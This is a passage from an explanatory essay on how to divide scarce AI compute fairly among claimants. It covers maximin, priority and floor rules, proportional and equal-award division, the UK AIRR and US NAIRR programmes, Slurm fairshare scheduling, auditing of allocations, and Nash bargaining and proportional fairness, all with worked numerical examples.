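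Dividing compute can produce equally extreme results. Suppose the evaluation team is looking for a failure so rare that it gets only one useful result (one unit) per 100 hours. The filling procedure gives the team about 655 of the 660 hours, and each claimant produces 6.5 units. If the team could get no results at all, it would freeze at zero immediately, and leximin would give the developer 264 hours and the university group 396, for 792 units each. The team's share therefore falls from 99% to nothing when its productivity falls from almost zero to zero, and a programme that can't measure this difference has no way to know which allocation is right.

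Rawls accepted that his principle had such implications for a society. He argued that giving priority to whoever gains most treats the others merely as means, which Kant's ethics forbids. Harsanyi found this argument forced, because refusing people a resource they had no prior right to does not use them as a means. If it did, he argued, sacrificing one person's urgent need to another's trivial one would be even worse.

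One alternative is the priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished from a concern for equality. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but not infinitely more, so a large enough gain to a better-off claimant can outweigh a small gain to a worse-off one. A programme could apply this view by scoring each claimant's output *y* as −1/y and maximizing the sum of the scores. An extra unit of output then counts about four times as much for a claimant with 100 units as for one with 200.

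With the rare-failure team, this scoring gives the developer 101 units, the university group 83 and the team 5.9. Compared with maximin, the team loses less than one unit, while the developer gains about 95 and the university group about 76. The team still receives 585 hours, but it would receive 1.3 if the programme scored output by its square root, which gives the worst-off much weaker priority. The priority view avoids maximin's absolute priority for the worst-off, but someone has to choose how much priority to give them, and in extreme cases that choice determines nearly the whole allocation.

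The other way out is a minimum floor. The programme guarantees every claimant a certain output and uses the remaining hours wherever they produce most. In the original 660-hour example, a floor of *f* units, anywhere from 0 to 360, yields a total output of

1,980 − 2.5f.

Each unit added to the floor lowers the total by 2.5 units, a trade-off that officials can state and defend. A floor of zero gives the utilitarian rule, and a floor of 360 gives maximin.

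| Rule | Developer | University group | Evaluation team | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 660 hours, 1,980 units | 0 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Floor of 150 units | 435 hours, 1,305 units | 75 hours, 150 units | 150 hours, 150 units | 1,605 |
| Priority view (−1/y) | 167 hours, 500 units | 204 hours, 409 units | 289 hours, 289 units | 1,198 |
| Maximin | 120 hours, 360 units | 180 hours, 360 units | 360 hours, 360 units | 1,080 |

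A floor measured in output can still be impossible to meet when a claimant is very unproductive. The programme couldn't guarantee the rare-failure team even 10 units, because that would take 1,000 hours. A floor measured in hours, such as 100 for each claimant, limits what any one of them can take, but it doesn't ensure that those hours will be enough.

### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi both predicted what people would choose if they didn't know their own position. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested these predictions on 145 subjects. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes the method in detail and combines these experiments with later ones in the United States, Canada and Poland.

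Students in groups of five read about four principles: maximizing the lowest income, maximizing the average, maximizing the average above a guaranteed floor, and maximizing the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. In a practice problem, one distribution ranged from $32,000 for the top income class to $12,000 for the bottom, and another from $21,000 to $15,000. Maximizing the lowest income meant choosing the second, which cost the top class $11,000 and gave the bottom class $3,000 more.

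The students had to pass a test on the principles. In the basic version of the experiment, they then made four individual choices, drew an income class from a bag after each one and received $1 for every $10,000 of that class's income. Finally, the group discussed the principles, for about 25 minutes on average, and tried to choose one unanimously by secret ballot. If it succeeded, the chosen principle determined which distributions could set the group's pay, and each student got a random place in one of them. If it failed, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

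The 1987 paper reports that subjects "overwhelmingly preferred" maximizing average income with a floor under the lowest incomes. In the combined results, 81 groups agreed on a principle, and 78% of them chose this one. Ten groups chose Harsanyi's principle, which maximizes the average with no floor, and only one chose to maximize the lowest income. One student liked the floor because "you're not going to walk away empty". Some groups worried about people starving, and others about weakening the incentive to work.

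To make the worst outcomes more vivid, the experimenters lowered the bottom incomes in some sessions. In others, they gave students $40 and had them choose how to divide losses from it. In one set of sessions, they removed every mention of justice. An income floor was popular at all four sites, but its size varied. The average was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year in North America and $19,700 in Poland. The stakes were tiny compared with a lifetime's income, so the experiments can't show what people would choose if the choice were permanent, as it is for Rawls. The students' choices are closer to those in a compute round, where the stakes are limited and another round follows.

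*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies in which 2,508 people faced a related choice. Each participant joined a group of four harvesting trees in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The participant decided whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the densest fields. Some participants knew which field was theirs, while the others chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their field. The other three group members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human.

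In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. In two much larger studies, they were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. Participants in the second of these larger studies played a game in real time. The effect persisted when participants knew that the others were bots. It was not statistically significant when the options were called only "Principle A" and "Principle B" and shown with charts of the results but no description in words.

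After the harvest, participants learned their new position and said what they would choose next time. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off repeated that choice even though they would now lose the assistant's help, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. When participants had chosen to maximize the harvest and that choice would now hurt them, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others repeated it.

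Harsanyi's dispute with Rawls was largely about risk, but attitudes to risk explained little in either set of experiments. In the 1987 study, students who were more willing to gamble were, if anything, slightly more in favour of maximizing the lowest income. In the first study by Weidinger and colleagues, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51.2%. Participants gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice made for other reasons.

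Hardly any of the student groups maximized the lowest income, while most of the online participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the online study offered only two options. Participants who wanted a guaranteed minimum and then as many trees as possible had to pick whichever option came closer. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed principles next.

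In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four language models from 2024 to divide sets of goods fairly. The models mostly favoured envy-free divisions and used maximin only to choose among them. Unlike people, who often minimize inequality, the models rarely did so, although GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently preferred the most equal division when they could pick from a list.

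## Dividing in proportion to claims

Maximin depends only on how well off each claimant ends up, regardless of what it asked for or is owed. Most real allocators start from requests. When requests total more than the supply, economists call the situation a claims problem, or a bankruptcy problem, after the standard example of a failed company that owes its creditors more than it has.

### Three ways to share a shortage

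Let *E* be the hours available and *cᵢ* the claim of claimant *i*, with the claims adding up to more than *E*. A division rule hands out all of *E* and gives nobody less than zero or more than its claim. The main rules are:

- **Proportional division.** Claimant *i* gets r × cᵢ, where r = E/(c₁ + … + cₙ).
- **Equal awards.** Everyone gets the same amount *a*, except that a claimant who asked for less than *a* gets its claim.
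- **Equal losses.** Everyone gets its claim minus the same amount *b*, except that a claimant who asked for less than *b* gets nothing.

Suppose the public programme has 660 GPU-hours, as before, and the developer asks for 600, the university group for 400 and the evaluation team for 320. The claims total 1,320, twice the supply, so proportional division gives each claimant half of their claim. Equal awards gives each 220 hours. Equal losses divides the 660-hour shortfall evenly, taking 220 hours off each claim. The table adds a year with less compute and a year with more, and lists the shares in the same order (developer, university group, evaluation team).

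| Hours available | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 136, 91, 73 | 100, 100, 100 | 250, 50, 0 |
| 660 | 300, 200, 160 | 220, 220, 220 | 380, 180, 100 |
| 1,020 | 464, 309, 247 | 350, 350, 320 | 500, 300, 220 |

In the lean year, an equal loss would push the evaluation team's allocation below zero, so it gets nothing and the other two teams lose 350 hours each. In the good year, an equal split would give the evaluation team more than it asked for, so it gets the 320 hours it requested and the other two share the rest.

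Proportional division treats every claimed hour equally, whoever claimed it. The equal-awards rule gives every claimant the same number of hours, except that no claimant gets more than it claimed. This rule applies maximin to hours instead of output, and it favours small claims. The equal-losses rule favours large claims and makes most sense when the claims are promises the programme has already made, since each claimant can then ask why it should give up more hours than anyone else.

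The same rules correspond to familiar taxes if people's incomes are the claims and the total income after tax is the amount to share. Proportional division is then a flat-rate tax, equal losses is a poll tax, and equal awards is a tax that takes all income above a certain level.

The Talmud contains a rule that combines these ideas. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed it in 1985. If the supply is less than half of the total claims, the allocator applies equal awards to half of each claim. If it is more than half, everyone first gets half of their claim, and the allocator applies equal losses to the other halves. With the claims above, the rule gives the same division as equal awards at 300 hours, proportional division at 660 and equal losses at 1,020.

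Proportional division has one practical advantage over the other rules, which is that it doesn't matter how organizations register. If the developer files two claims of 300 hours, it still gets 300 in total. Under equal awards, splitting pays, as it did earlier when the university group registered as two laboratories. Under equal losses, splitting would cut the developer's total from 380 to 270, so claimants would have a reason to merge instead. A university that can't tell which of its laboratories are really separate may prefer proportional division for this reason alone. The drawback is that inflating a request pays, as it would have for South in the first example. (Despite the name, proportional fairness is a different idea, which concerns percentage gains and not claims.)

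### What can ground a claim

Requesting a share doesn't by itself justify receiving one. Aristotle thought shares should depend on merit, but he noted that people disagree about what merit is. Democrats point to free citizenship, oligarchs to wealth or birth, and aristocrats to excellence.

Research computing has the same disagreement. For *FAIR-Compute* (2026), Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues interviewed seven British organizations that run, fund or set policy for shared research computers, and surveyed ten people who manage such machines or represent their users. They found no agreed definition of a fair allocation. Some people wanted shares to follow scientific merit, some wanted them to follow the money each party put in, and others wanted equal access or priority for national goals.

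The choice among these grounds can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose the developer, the university group and the evaluation team contributed £8 million, £2 million and £1 million to the programme, and a panel scored their proposals 2, 5 and 4. Proportional division then has at least three possible answers:

| Ground of the claim | Developer | University group | Evaluation team |
|---|---|---|---|
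| Hours requested | 300 | 200 | 160 |
| Money contributed | 480 | 120 | 60 |
| Merit score | 120 | 300 | 240 |

Merit scores also create a mathematical difficulty because, unlike hours and pounds, they usually have no natural zero. If the panel had started its scale ten points higher and given 12, 15 and 14, its judgment of the proposals would be the same, but the shares would change to about 193, 241 and 225 hours. Dividing in proportion to scores only makes sense if a proposal that scores 4 deserves twice as much as one that scores 2, and few panels would claim that.

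When several parties buy a machine together, it is natural to divide its time by contribution, since they might not have joined without a share in return. EuroHPC does this between governments. Under the 2021 EU regulation that re-established the partnership, the Union's share of time on each top-end supercomputer is proportional to what it paid towards the machine, up to half of the total time. Researchers then submit proposals to compete for time within that share. Dividing by contribution works poorly when the aim is to help people who can't pay, which is often why a government set up the programme.

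If compute hours are divided according to need, someone has to decide what counts as needing them. A developer with its own cluster may want 600 more hours but be able to manage without them. A claim based on public mission is made on behalf of citizens rather than the applicant, so it depends on whether the work will serve them.

Programmes can combine grounds by meeting some claims first. If the government considers safety testing urgent and reserves the evaluation team's full 320 hours, 340 hours remain for the other two claims, which total 1,000. Proportional division then gives the developer 204 hours and the university group 136, each 32% less than without the reservation.

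### The UK's AI Research Resource

The British government's AI Research Resource (AIRR) awards time on AI supercomputers to universities, companies and public bodies. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page lists two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Applicants can choose among three routes on Isambard-AI, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* (UKRI is UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder):

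| Route | GPU-hours | Length | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3 months | Researchers from universities, industry and other UK organizations |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | Up to 3 months | UK-registered micro, small and medium-sized organizations |
| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Anyone whose project fits the government's AI for Science priorities |

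The small routes are open to applications all year, and decisions are quick. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* lists uses for the Gateway route, including trying AI supercomputing for the first time and testing code before a larger application.

UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) sets out a more elaborate process for the large awards. The call closed in July with a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours, enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. Applicants review up to five of one another's proposals each, and UKRI rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the reviewing deadline. It assigns the proposals so that reviewers' scores cannot affect the ranking of their own applications, which removes the incentive to mark down a competitor.

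UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets hours first, and the middle tier may get what is left. If there aren't enough hours for a whole tier, UKRI chooses among its proposals partly by lottery.

Suppose the projects in the middle tier request four times the remaining hours. Proportional division would give every project a quarter of its request, while a lottery could give each a one-in-four chance of its full request. Each project's expected hours are the same, but under the lottery some projects run at full size and the rest don't run at all. The lottery is better if most of the projects would be useless at a quarter of their size. It also avoids relying on reviewers to rank good proposals when they can't do so reliably. But because each pool of reviewers has its own budget, a proposal in a strong pool could lose while a weaker one in another pool wins.

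The call uses nearly every ground for a claim. UKRI asks reviewers to judge how well a project fits the priority areas, how ambitious and credible it is, and whether the work depends on getting more compute. Companies, unlike universities, must also contribute their own money. For a small company's feasibility study, the awarded compute can make up at most 70% of the eligible project costs, so a company that receives compute worth £70,000 must fund at least £30,000 of other costs itself. For a medium-sized company developing a product, the limit is 35%.

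The call follows the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published by the UK government's science and technology department, DSIT. The roadmap criticizes earlier allocation for filling machines instead of seeking results, and promises "big bets over small wins". It also adopts the principle of "Inclusivity, but not equality", which means that anyone may apply but the government will not spread capacity thinly. This rejects equal awards fairly explicitly. It also rejects proportional division, since giving every applicant the same fraction of its request would spread the hours thinly.

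DSIT divides the capacity into tracks for general users, for research on national missions such as fusion energy and medicine, and for two government bodies. These are the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Each body decides how to use its own reserved capacity. UKRI can pause any open-access project to make room for urgent national needs, so the government can override even a successful applicant's claim.

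Reservations deprive nobody while there is enough compute for everyone, as there was at first on the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR). Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, describes a baseline evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which counted 414 projects at 43 universities. Capacity met demand during the period the evaluation covered, so strictly speaking AIRR did not yet have a claims problem. But the consultants saw early signs that capacity was starting to limit demand, particularly as the Sovereign AI programme allocated more time.

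The government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, but that may not end the shortage. A second consultancy, Technopolis, expects British demand for AI compute to grow about thirtyfold by 2031, from 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion, although public machines don't serve most of this demand. Salmon also reports that AI appears to be growing fastest in the arts and humanities, judging by five years of publications. Those fields are not among the open-access call's priority areas. Their researchers can use the Gateway route, but its largest award is 1/140 of the largest open-access award.

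### The United States' pilot becomes permanent

The US National Science Foundation launched the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of the foundation's research infrastructure.

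In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). NSF says the centre will coordinate computing providers, bring together data, models and tools, and run the national portal.

NAIRR divides a pool that many owners supply. GPU-hours on different machines differ in value, so proportional division needs a common unit. Another American programme, ACCESS, awards researchers credits that they can exchange for time on different machines, at rates based on the machines' performance in tests. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend something similar for Britain. Setting the exchange rates would be an allocation decision, because if a GPU-hour required too many credits, every group that depends on GPUs would get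 fewer hours.

### Fairshare scheduling

An award determines how many hours a group may use over several months. It doesn't determine whose job runs next on Tuesday morning. On many research clusters a program called Slurm does that, by giving each waiting job a priority score. In simplified form, the score is

w₁ × waiting time + w₂ × fairshare + w₃ × service level + w₄ × job size + …

where the administrators choose the weights. The fairshare term lowers the priority of groups that have recently used a lot, and old use gradually stops counting. With a half-life of one week, 800 GPU-hours count as 400 after a week and 200 after two.

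Slurm's classic formula for the fairshare term is 2^(−U/S), where *S* is the share of the machine that administrators assigned to a group and *U* is the group's share of recent use. A group that has used exactly its share scores 0.5, and one that has used nothing scores 1. Suppose North and South, the research groups from the first example, have equal shares, and North accounts for 80% of recent use. North scores 2^(−1.6), or 0.33, and South scores 0.76.

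When the queue is busy, fairshare pulls each group's use towards its assigned share. It is in effect continuous proportional division, with the assigned share as the claim. It also handles a perishable resource better than a fixed quota does. If South goes away for a week, North can use the whole machine, and South goes to the front of the queue when it comes back.

The weights determine how much fairshare affects whose job runs first. Suppose North's job has waited long enough to score 0.6 for waiting time, while South's was just submitted and scores zero. If both terms have a weight of 1,000, North's job gets 930 points and runs before South's, which gets 758. If the administrators double the weight on fairshare, South's job runs first, with 1,516 points to 1,260.

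Zachariadis and colleagues tested many combinations of weights on a simulated busy cluster and found none that was best on every measure. One setting kept 87.4% of the cluster in use, with an average wait of 380 minutes. Another cut the wait to 342 minutes and kept almost as much of the cluster in use, but slightly widened the gap in delay between the best-served and worst-served accounts.

Facilities combine these methods according to which resource is scarce. JASMIN, a British facility for environmental science, is short of storage, not processors, so it applies a simple fairshare rule to computing and offers spare capacity to outsiders. DiRAC, which serves physicists and astronomers, is short of processor time. It awards credits after two reviews, one of the science and one of the computing request, and handles about 67 applications a round. Credits expire if a project doesn't use them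 within the quarter. Reviews like these take months, and some operators reported spending 60 to 100 person-hours on them. A small group may reasonably conclude that a few thousand hours of computing aren't worth the effort of applying, which is an argument for quick routes like AIRR's Gateway.

### Checking an allocation afterwards

A programme that divides reserved hours fairly may still divide useful work unfairly. Most accounting systems record occupancy, the hours that a job reserved, rather than utilization, the hours in which the chips did useful work. Suppose the three claimants reserve the 300, 200 and 160 hours that proportional division gave them, and the developer's chips work for half of that time while the others' work for 90% of it. Each claimant got 50% of its claim in reserved hours, but in useful hours the developer got 25% and the others got 45%.

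Some of this waste is a sensible precaution. Users have to state in advance how long a job will take, and the scheduler may kill it if it runs over. They rarely know the exact time, so they ask for extra. Zachariadis and colleagues treat this padding as a permanent feature of shared computing. They mainly recommend that facilities keep a common record of the resources each job requested and consumed, its account and whether it finished, along with an anonymous reason whenever they refuse a request. Such a record is still a long way off. The team asked British facilities for job logs but couldn't obtain any on workable terms, so it had to base its simulations on data from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University in the United States.

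With such records, a programme can compare what each group requested with what it used and adjust the group's future priority. DiRAC already reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%. Under its guidance for AIRR's earlier Innovator route, UKRI made a similar check in advance by holding back part of each award until the group had shown that its plans were feasible and would work at scale.

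Penalties for under-use can encourage waste, since a group that is about to miss its target can run pointless jobs until it meets it. High utilization also doesn't prove that the research is good. One facility director told the FAIR-Compute team that scientific output is "poorly correlated with the allocation units being used". The team therefore wants facilities to report at least one measure of results alongside utilization. The AIRR evaluation made a start on measuring results by asking users, about two-fifths of whom said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. These users had a reason to answer favorably because they had received free compute.

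Records can also show whether a better scheduler would have helped. Zachariadis and colleagues compared simple rules with a benchmark that knew every job in advance, on a simulated workload with heavy competition for the machine:

| Scheduler | Average wait (minutes) | Average slowdown | Gap between accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 112.7 | 4.11 | 102.1 |
| Priority by job size | 81.1 | 1.86 | 17.4 |
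| Tuned weights | 82.8 | 2.05 | 24.1 |
| Full-information benchmark | 83.5 | 1.76 | 17.4 |

Slowdown is the time from submission to completion divided by the job's running time. The last column is the difference in average slowdown between the worst-served and best-served accounts. The simple priority rules came close to the benchmark and slightly beat it on waiting time, which the benchmark wasn't designed to minimize. A facility can therefore get most of the available improvement by tuning the scheduler it already has. On the real Anvil workload, where only about a quarter of the machine was in use, the choice of rule made little difference.

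The simple rules did much worse when the team gave 500 simulated jobs deadlines and scientific values. The benchmark finished every job on time and preserved all 2,388 units of value, while the simple rules finished about 340 jobs on time and preserved 1,552 to 1,612 units, or roughly two-thirds. The simple rules also had shorter average waits and kept more of the machine busy, so an auditor who looked only at those figures would have preferred them to the benchmark.

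Checking gets harder when facilities join a federation, in which jobs can move from one machine to another. The FAIR-Compute team simulated an idle system, A, and a busy one, B. Without transfers, jobs waited 127.8 minutes on average. Sending each job to whichever system could apparently finish it soonest cut the average wait to 4 minutes, but it moved 5,974 jobs from A to B as well as 13,402 from B to A. The team compares this to road traffic, where drivers who each pick their own fastest route can slow everybody down. A more cautious policy moved a job only if the move would save enough time and the receiving system had room. Jobs then waited 9 minutes on average, and transfers from A to B fell to 1,748.

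The extra five minutes may be justified to protect the receiving system's users, especially if they have a claim to it because their institution paid for it. But the simulation did not measure how much longer those users waited because of the visitors, so it can't show how much protection they need.

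## The Nash bargaining solution and proportional fairness

Unlike the rules for claims, the Nash bargaining solution takes into account what each party would have without an agreement. Nash had in mind bargainers such as two trading nations, or an employer and a trade union. Decades later, network engineers used the same product of utilities to share transmission capacity, a problem much closer to dividing a cluster.

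### Nash's four axioms

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two parties who can cooperate in several ways, but only if both consent. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of each other's preferences. He listed conditions (axioms) that the outcome should satisfy, rather than modelling offers and counter-offers, and proved that only one formula satisfies them all.

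Let *S* be the set of utility pairs that the parties can reach, *z* = (z₁, z₂) the disagreement point, and f(S, z) the pair that the rule selects. The axioms are:

- Pareto efficiency: no pair in *S* gives both parties more than f(S, z) does.
- Symmetry: parties in interchangeable positions get equal utilities. If z₁ = z₂, and *S* contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), then f₁ = f₂.
- Scale invariance: the units and the zero point of each party's utility don't matter. Replacing each uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive, turns fᵢ into aᵢfᵢ + bᵢ.
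- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that nobody chose changes nothing. If *S* lies inside a larger set *T* with the same disagreement point, and f(T, z) is in *S*, then f(S, z) = f(T, z).

The only rule that satisfies all four selects the pair with the largest value of

(u₁ − z₁)(u₂ − z₂)

among those that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff.

Nash built scale invariance into his definition of utility instead of including it in his numbered list. Like Harsanyi, he measured utility by people's choices between gambles, which don't determine its unit or zero point. He also assumed that *S* is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The parties can reach any point on that segment by tossing a weighted coin to choose between the two agreements at its ends.

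In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack can swap nine belongings but have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. This doesn't mean that Bill does better, because their units aren't comparable. If the two could also pay each other, and each extra dollar was worth about as much to them as the one before, the solution would give them the same profit in dollars. This makes the solution a natural starting point for companies dividing AI revenue.

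### Why the axioms lead to a product

The first cluster example shows most of the proof. North and South could finish any numbers of experiments with n + 4s ≤ 200, and the largest product was at 100 for North and 25 for South. Now count North's experiments in hundreds and South's in batches of 25. The limit becomes

n′ + s′ ≤ 2,

which is the same for both groups. Symmetry and efficiency therefore select one unit each. Scale invariance converts this back into 100 experiments and 25.

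Most bargaining problems don't become symmetric so neatly. For these, Nash rescales the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the pair with the largest product is (1, 1). No pair in *S* can then add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could raise the product above 1 by moving a very small distance from (1, 1) towards it, because a small step from (1, 1) that raises the sum also raises the product. So *S* fits inside a larger symmetric region whose edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1) in that region. Since (1, 1) is also in *S*, independence of irrelevant alternatives makes it the solution for *S*.

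Efficiency is the least controversial of the four axioms. Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that the proof works without it if the parties do better than they would by disagreeing.

The symmetry axiom is easier to question. Nash used it to express equal bargaining skill, not equal moral worth, and an allocator may have reason to favour one party, such as when that party represents more people. Dropping the axiom gives a weighted version of the solution, which raises each party's gain to a power before multiplying the gains.

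Scale invariance rules out any comparison of how well off the parties are. This suits an allocator who can't make such comparisons, but anyone who thinks fairness means helping the worse-off party will reject the axiom. The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the independence axiom instead.

### Dividing the 660 hours

The product extends directly to three claimants. If the developer, the university group and the evaluation team get h₁, h₂ and h₃ hours, and all three get nothing without an agreement, the programme maximizes

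3h₁ × 2h₂ × h₃ = 6h₁h₂h₃.

The product of numbers with a fixed total is largest when the numbers are equal, so each claimant gets 220 hours. Their outputs are 660, 440 and 220 units.

Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that Nash's axioms extend to any number of players, but that economists have no standard model of how more than two people would negotiate. For two parties they have several, including one Nash proposed in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950). So with three claimants, the Nash product is easier to defend as a standard for an allocator than as a prediction of what the claimants would agree on by themselves.

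Suppose the developer could produce 180 units elsewhere, but only if it stays out of the programme. Its gain from joining is now 3h₁ − 180, or 3(h₁ − 60). The developer first gets 60 hours to replace those 180 units, and the programme splits the other 600 hours equally, so the shares become 260, 200 and 200 hours.

The developer's share depends on whether it really gives up those 180 units by joining. If they come from its own machine, which it would run anyway, joining still adds 3h₁ units and the shares go back to 220 hours each. If the programme instead maximises the product of everyone's total output, including the 180 units, the developer gets 180 hours and the others get 240 each. The same 180 units can therefore raise the developer's share by 40 hours, leave it unchanged or reduce it by 40. An allocator has to find out what would happen to the developer's other work, and the developer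 has a motive to exaggerate its outside option.

If the programme counts the evaluation team's output in units ten times smaller, the team produces 10 units an hour, but the Nash shares stay at 220 hours each. The maximin shares change from 120, 180 and 360 hours to about 236, 354 and 71, because bringing every team to *t* units now takes t/3 + t/2 + t/10 hours. This independence from units is the best argument for the Nash solution when a programme can't say how many safety tests are worth one product improvement.

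The same property can look wasteful. The evaluation team that got one useful result per 100 hours received about 655 hours under maximin. The Nash solution gives it 220 hours, the same as it would get if it were a hundred times as productive. That is much less extreme than maximin, but a third of the programme's compute still produces only 2.2 useful results.

### Proportional fairness

Maximizing a product of positive numbers is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms. The mathematician Frank Kelly used the logarithmic form for communication networks, where many users send data over shared links, and called the resulting allocation proportionally fair.

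Let u* be the utilities that maximize Σ log uᵢ, and let *u* be any other feasible set of utilities. Move a small fraction ε of the way from u* to *u*. Each claimant's logarithm changes by about ε(uᵢ − uᵢ*)/uᵢ*. The total can't rise, because u* was already the best, so

Σ (uᵢ − uᵢ*)/uᵢ* ≤ 0.

If an allocation has the largest product, no change to it produces percentage gains that outweigh the percentage losses. Conversely, any allocation that passes this test has the largest product, because a logarithm's curve never rises above its tangent.

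At 220 hours each, moving 22 hours from the team to the developer raises the developer's output by 10% and lowers the team's by 10%, so the percentage changes sum to zero. The maximin division fails the test because moving 12 hours from the team's 360 to the developer's 120 raises the developer's output by 10% and lowers the team's by only 3.3%.

The condition also guarantees every claimant a minimum. If we switch from u* to an allocation that gives claimant i its maximum, Mᵢ, and the other n − 1 claimants nothing, each of the others loses 100%. Mᵢ/uᵢ* − 1 therefore can't exceed n − 1, so uᵢ* ≥ Mᵢ/n. With three claimants, each gets at least a third of what it could produce with the whole machine to itself.

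Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, use a small network to show how proportional fairness differs from maximin. One user sends data over two links, and each link also carries one other user's data. If each link can carry 90 units, maximin gives all three users 45. Proportional fairness gives the two-link user 30 and the others 60, because each unit for the two-link user takes capacity on both links. This raises the total from 135 to 150. Whether it is fair depends on whether the two-link user chose the longer route, the same question Dworkin raises about expensive tastes.

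Networks can reach this allocation without anyone solving the problem centrally. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) analysed schemes in which senders raise their rates steadily and cut them in proportion when they receive congestion signals. These signals work like prices, and the rates settle at a proportionally fair allocation. Mo and Walrand designed a version in which each sender measures only its own delays. In their simulation of five connections with different delays, the fastest connection had 3.1 times the throughput of the slowest under the standard protocol of the time, and about 1.3 times under theirs. A cluster could also use congestion prices, although a training job can't always slow down as smoothly as a file transfer.

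### One family of rules

Mo and Walrand also put the main rules on a single scale. Choose a number α of zero or more and maximize

Σ uᵢ^(1−α)/(1−α).

When α is 1, this expression would divide by zero, so Σ log uᵢ replaces it. An extra unit of output for a claimant with output *u* counts in proportion to 1/u^α. If one claimant has half another's output, its next unit counts 2^α times as much.

In the 660-hour example, let rᵢ be claimant i's output per hour. The sum is largest when an extra hour would add the same amount to it whichever claimant received the hour. For any α above zero, this makes each claimant's hours proportional to rᵢ^((1−α)/α). The table lists the results for the developer, the university group and the evaluation team, in that order.

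| α | Hours | Output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 660, 0, 0 | 1,980, 0, 0 | 1,980 |
| 1/2 | 330, 220, 110 | 990, 440, 110 | 1,540 |
| 1 (Nash) | 220, 220, 220 | 660, 440, 220 | 1,320 |
| 2 | 167, 204, 289 | 500, 409, 289 | 1,198 |
| 10 | 129, 185, 346 | 386, 371, 346 | 1,103 |
| Limit as α grows (maximin) | 120, 180, 360 | 360, 360, 360 | 1,080 |

The square-root utility used against Harsanyi's argument corresponds to α = 1/2, and the priority view with scores of −1/y corresponds to α = 2. A more productive claimant gets more hours when α is below 1 and fewer when α is above 1. When α equals 1, productivity has no effect on the hours, at least if output is proportional to hours.

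The Nash solution is also the only member of the family that needs no common unit. If the programme counts the team's output in units ten times smaller, the team's share rises from 110 to 440 hours when α is 1/2, and falls from 289 to about 130 when α is 2. An official who wants to set α therefore has to settle the units first, rather than leave them to whoever designed the reporting form.

Engineers sometimes use "proportional fairness" more loosely. *Fair Resource Allocation for Fleet Intelligence* (Baser, Kale and colleagues, 2025) divides a cloud's computing power among devices such as camera drones, which also have some of their own. It models each device's accuracy as its total compute raised to a power between 0 and 1, and maximizes the sum of the accuracies. The paper calls the resulting condition proportional fairness, but the method adds up absolute gains in accuracy instead of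 percentage gains, so it is the utilitarian rule with diminishing returns.

Suppose two drones have equally hard tasks, one has 1 unit of compute and the other has 2, and the cloud has 3 units to give. The method gives the first drone 2 units and the second 1, so both end up with 3. Having more compute of its own reduces a drone's share, whereas a better outside option increases a bargainer's share. In simulations, the method beat other approaches by up to 25% when the devices were running models and 11% when they were training them, but leximin did better for the worst-off device.

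### A market with equal budgets

The product of utilities also has an interpretation that involves no bargaining. Suppose North and South now share a cluster with 100 daytime hours and 100 night-time hours. North's work needs people at their desks, so it gets 4 units from a daytime hour and 1 from a night-time hour. South gets 2 units from a daytime hour and 1 from a night-time hour. The university gives each group 150 tokens, which are worthless outside the cluster, and looks for prices at which the groups together buy exactly the hours available.

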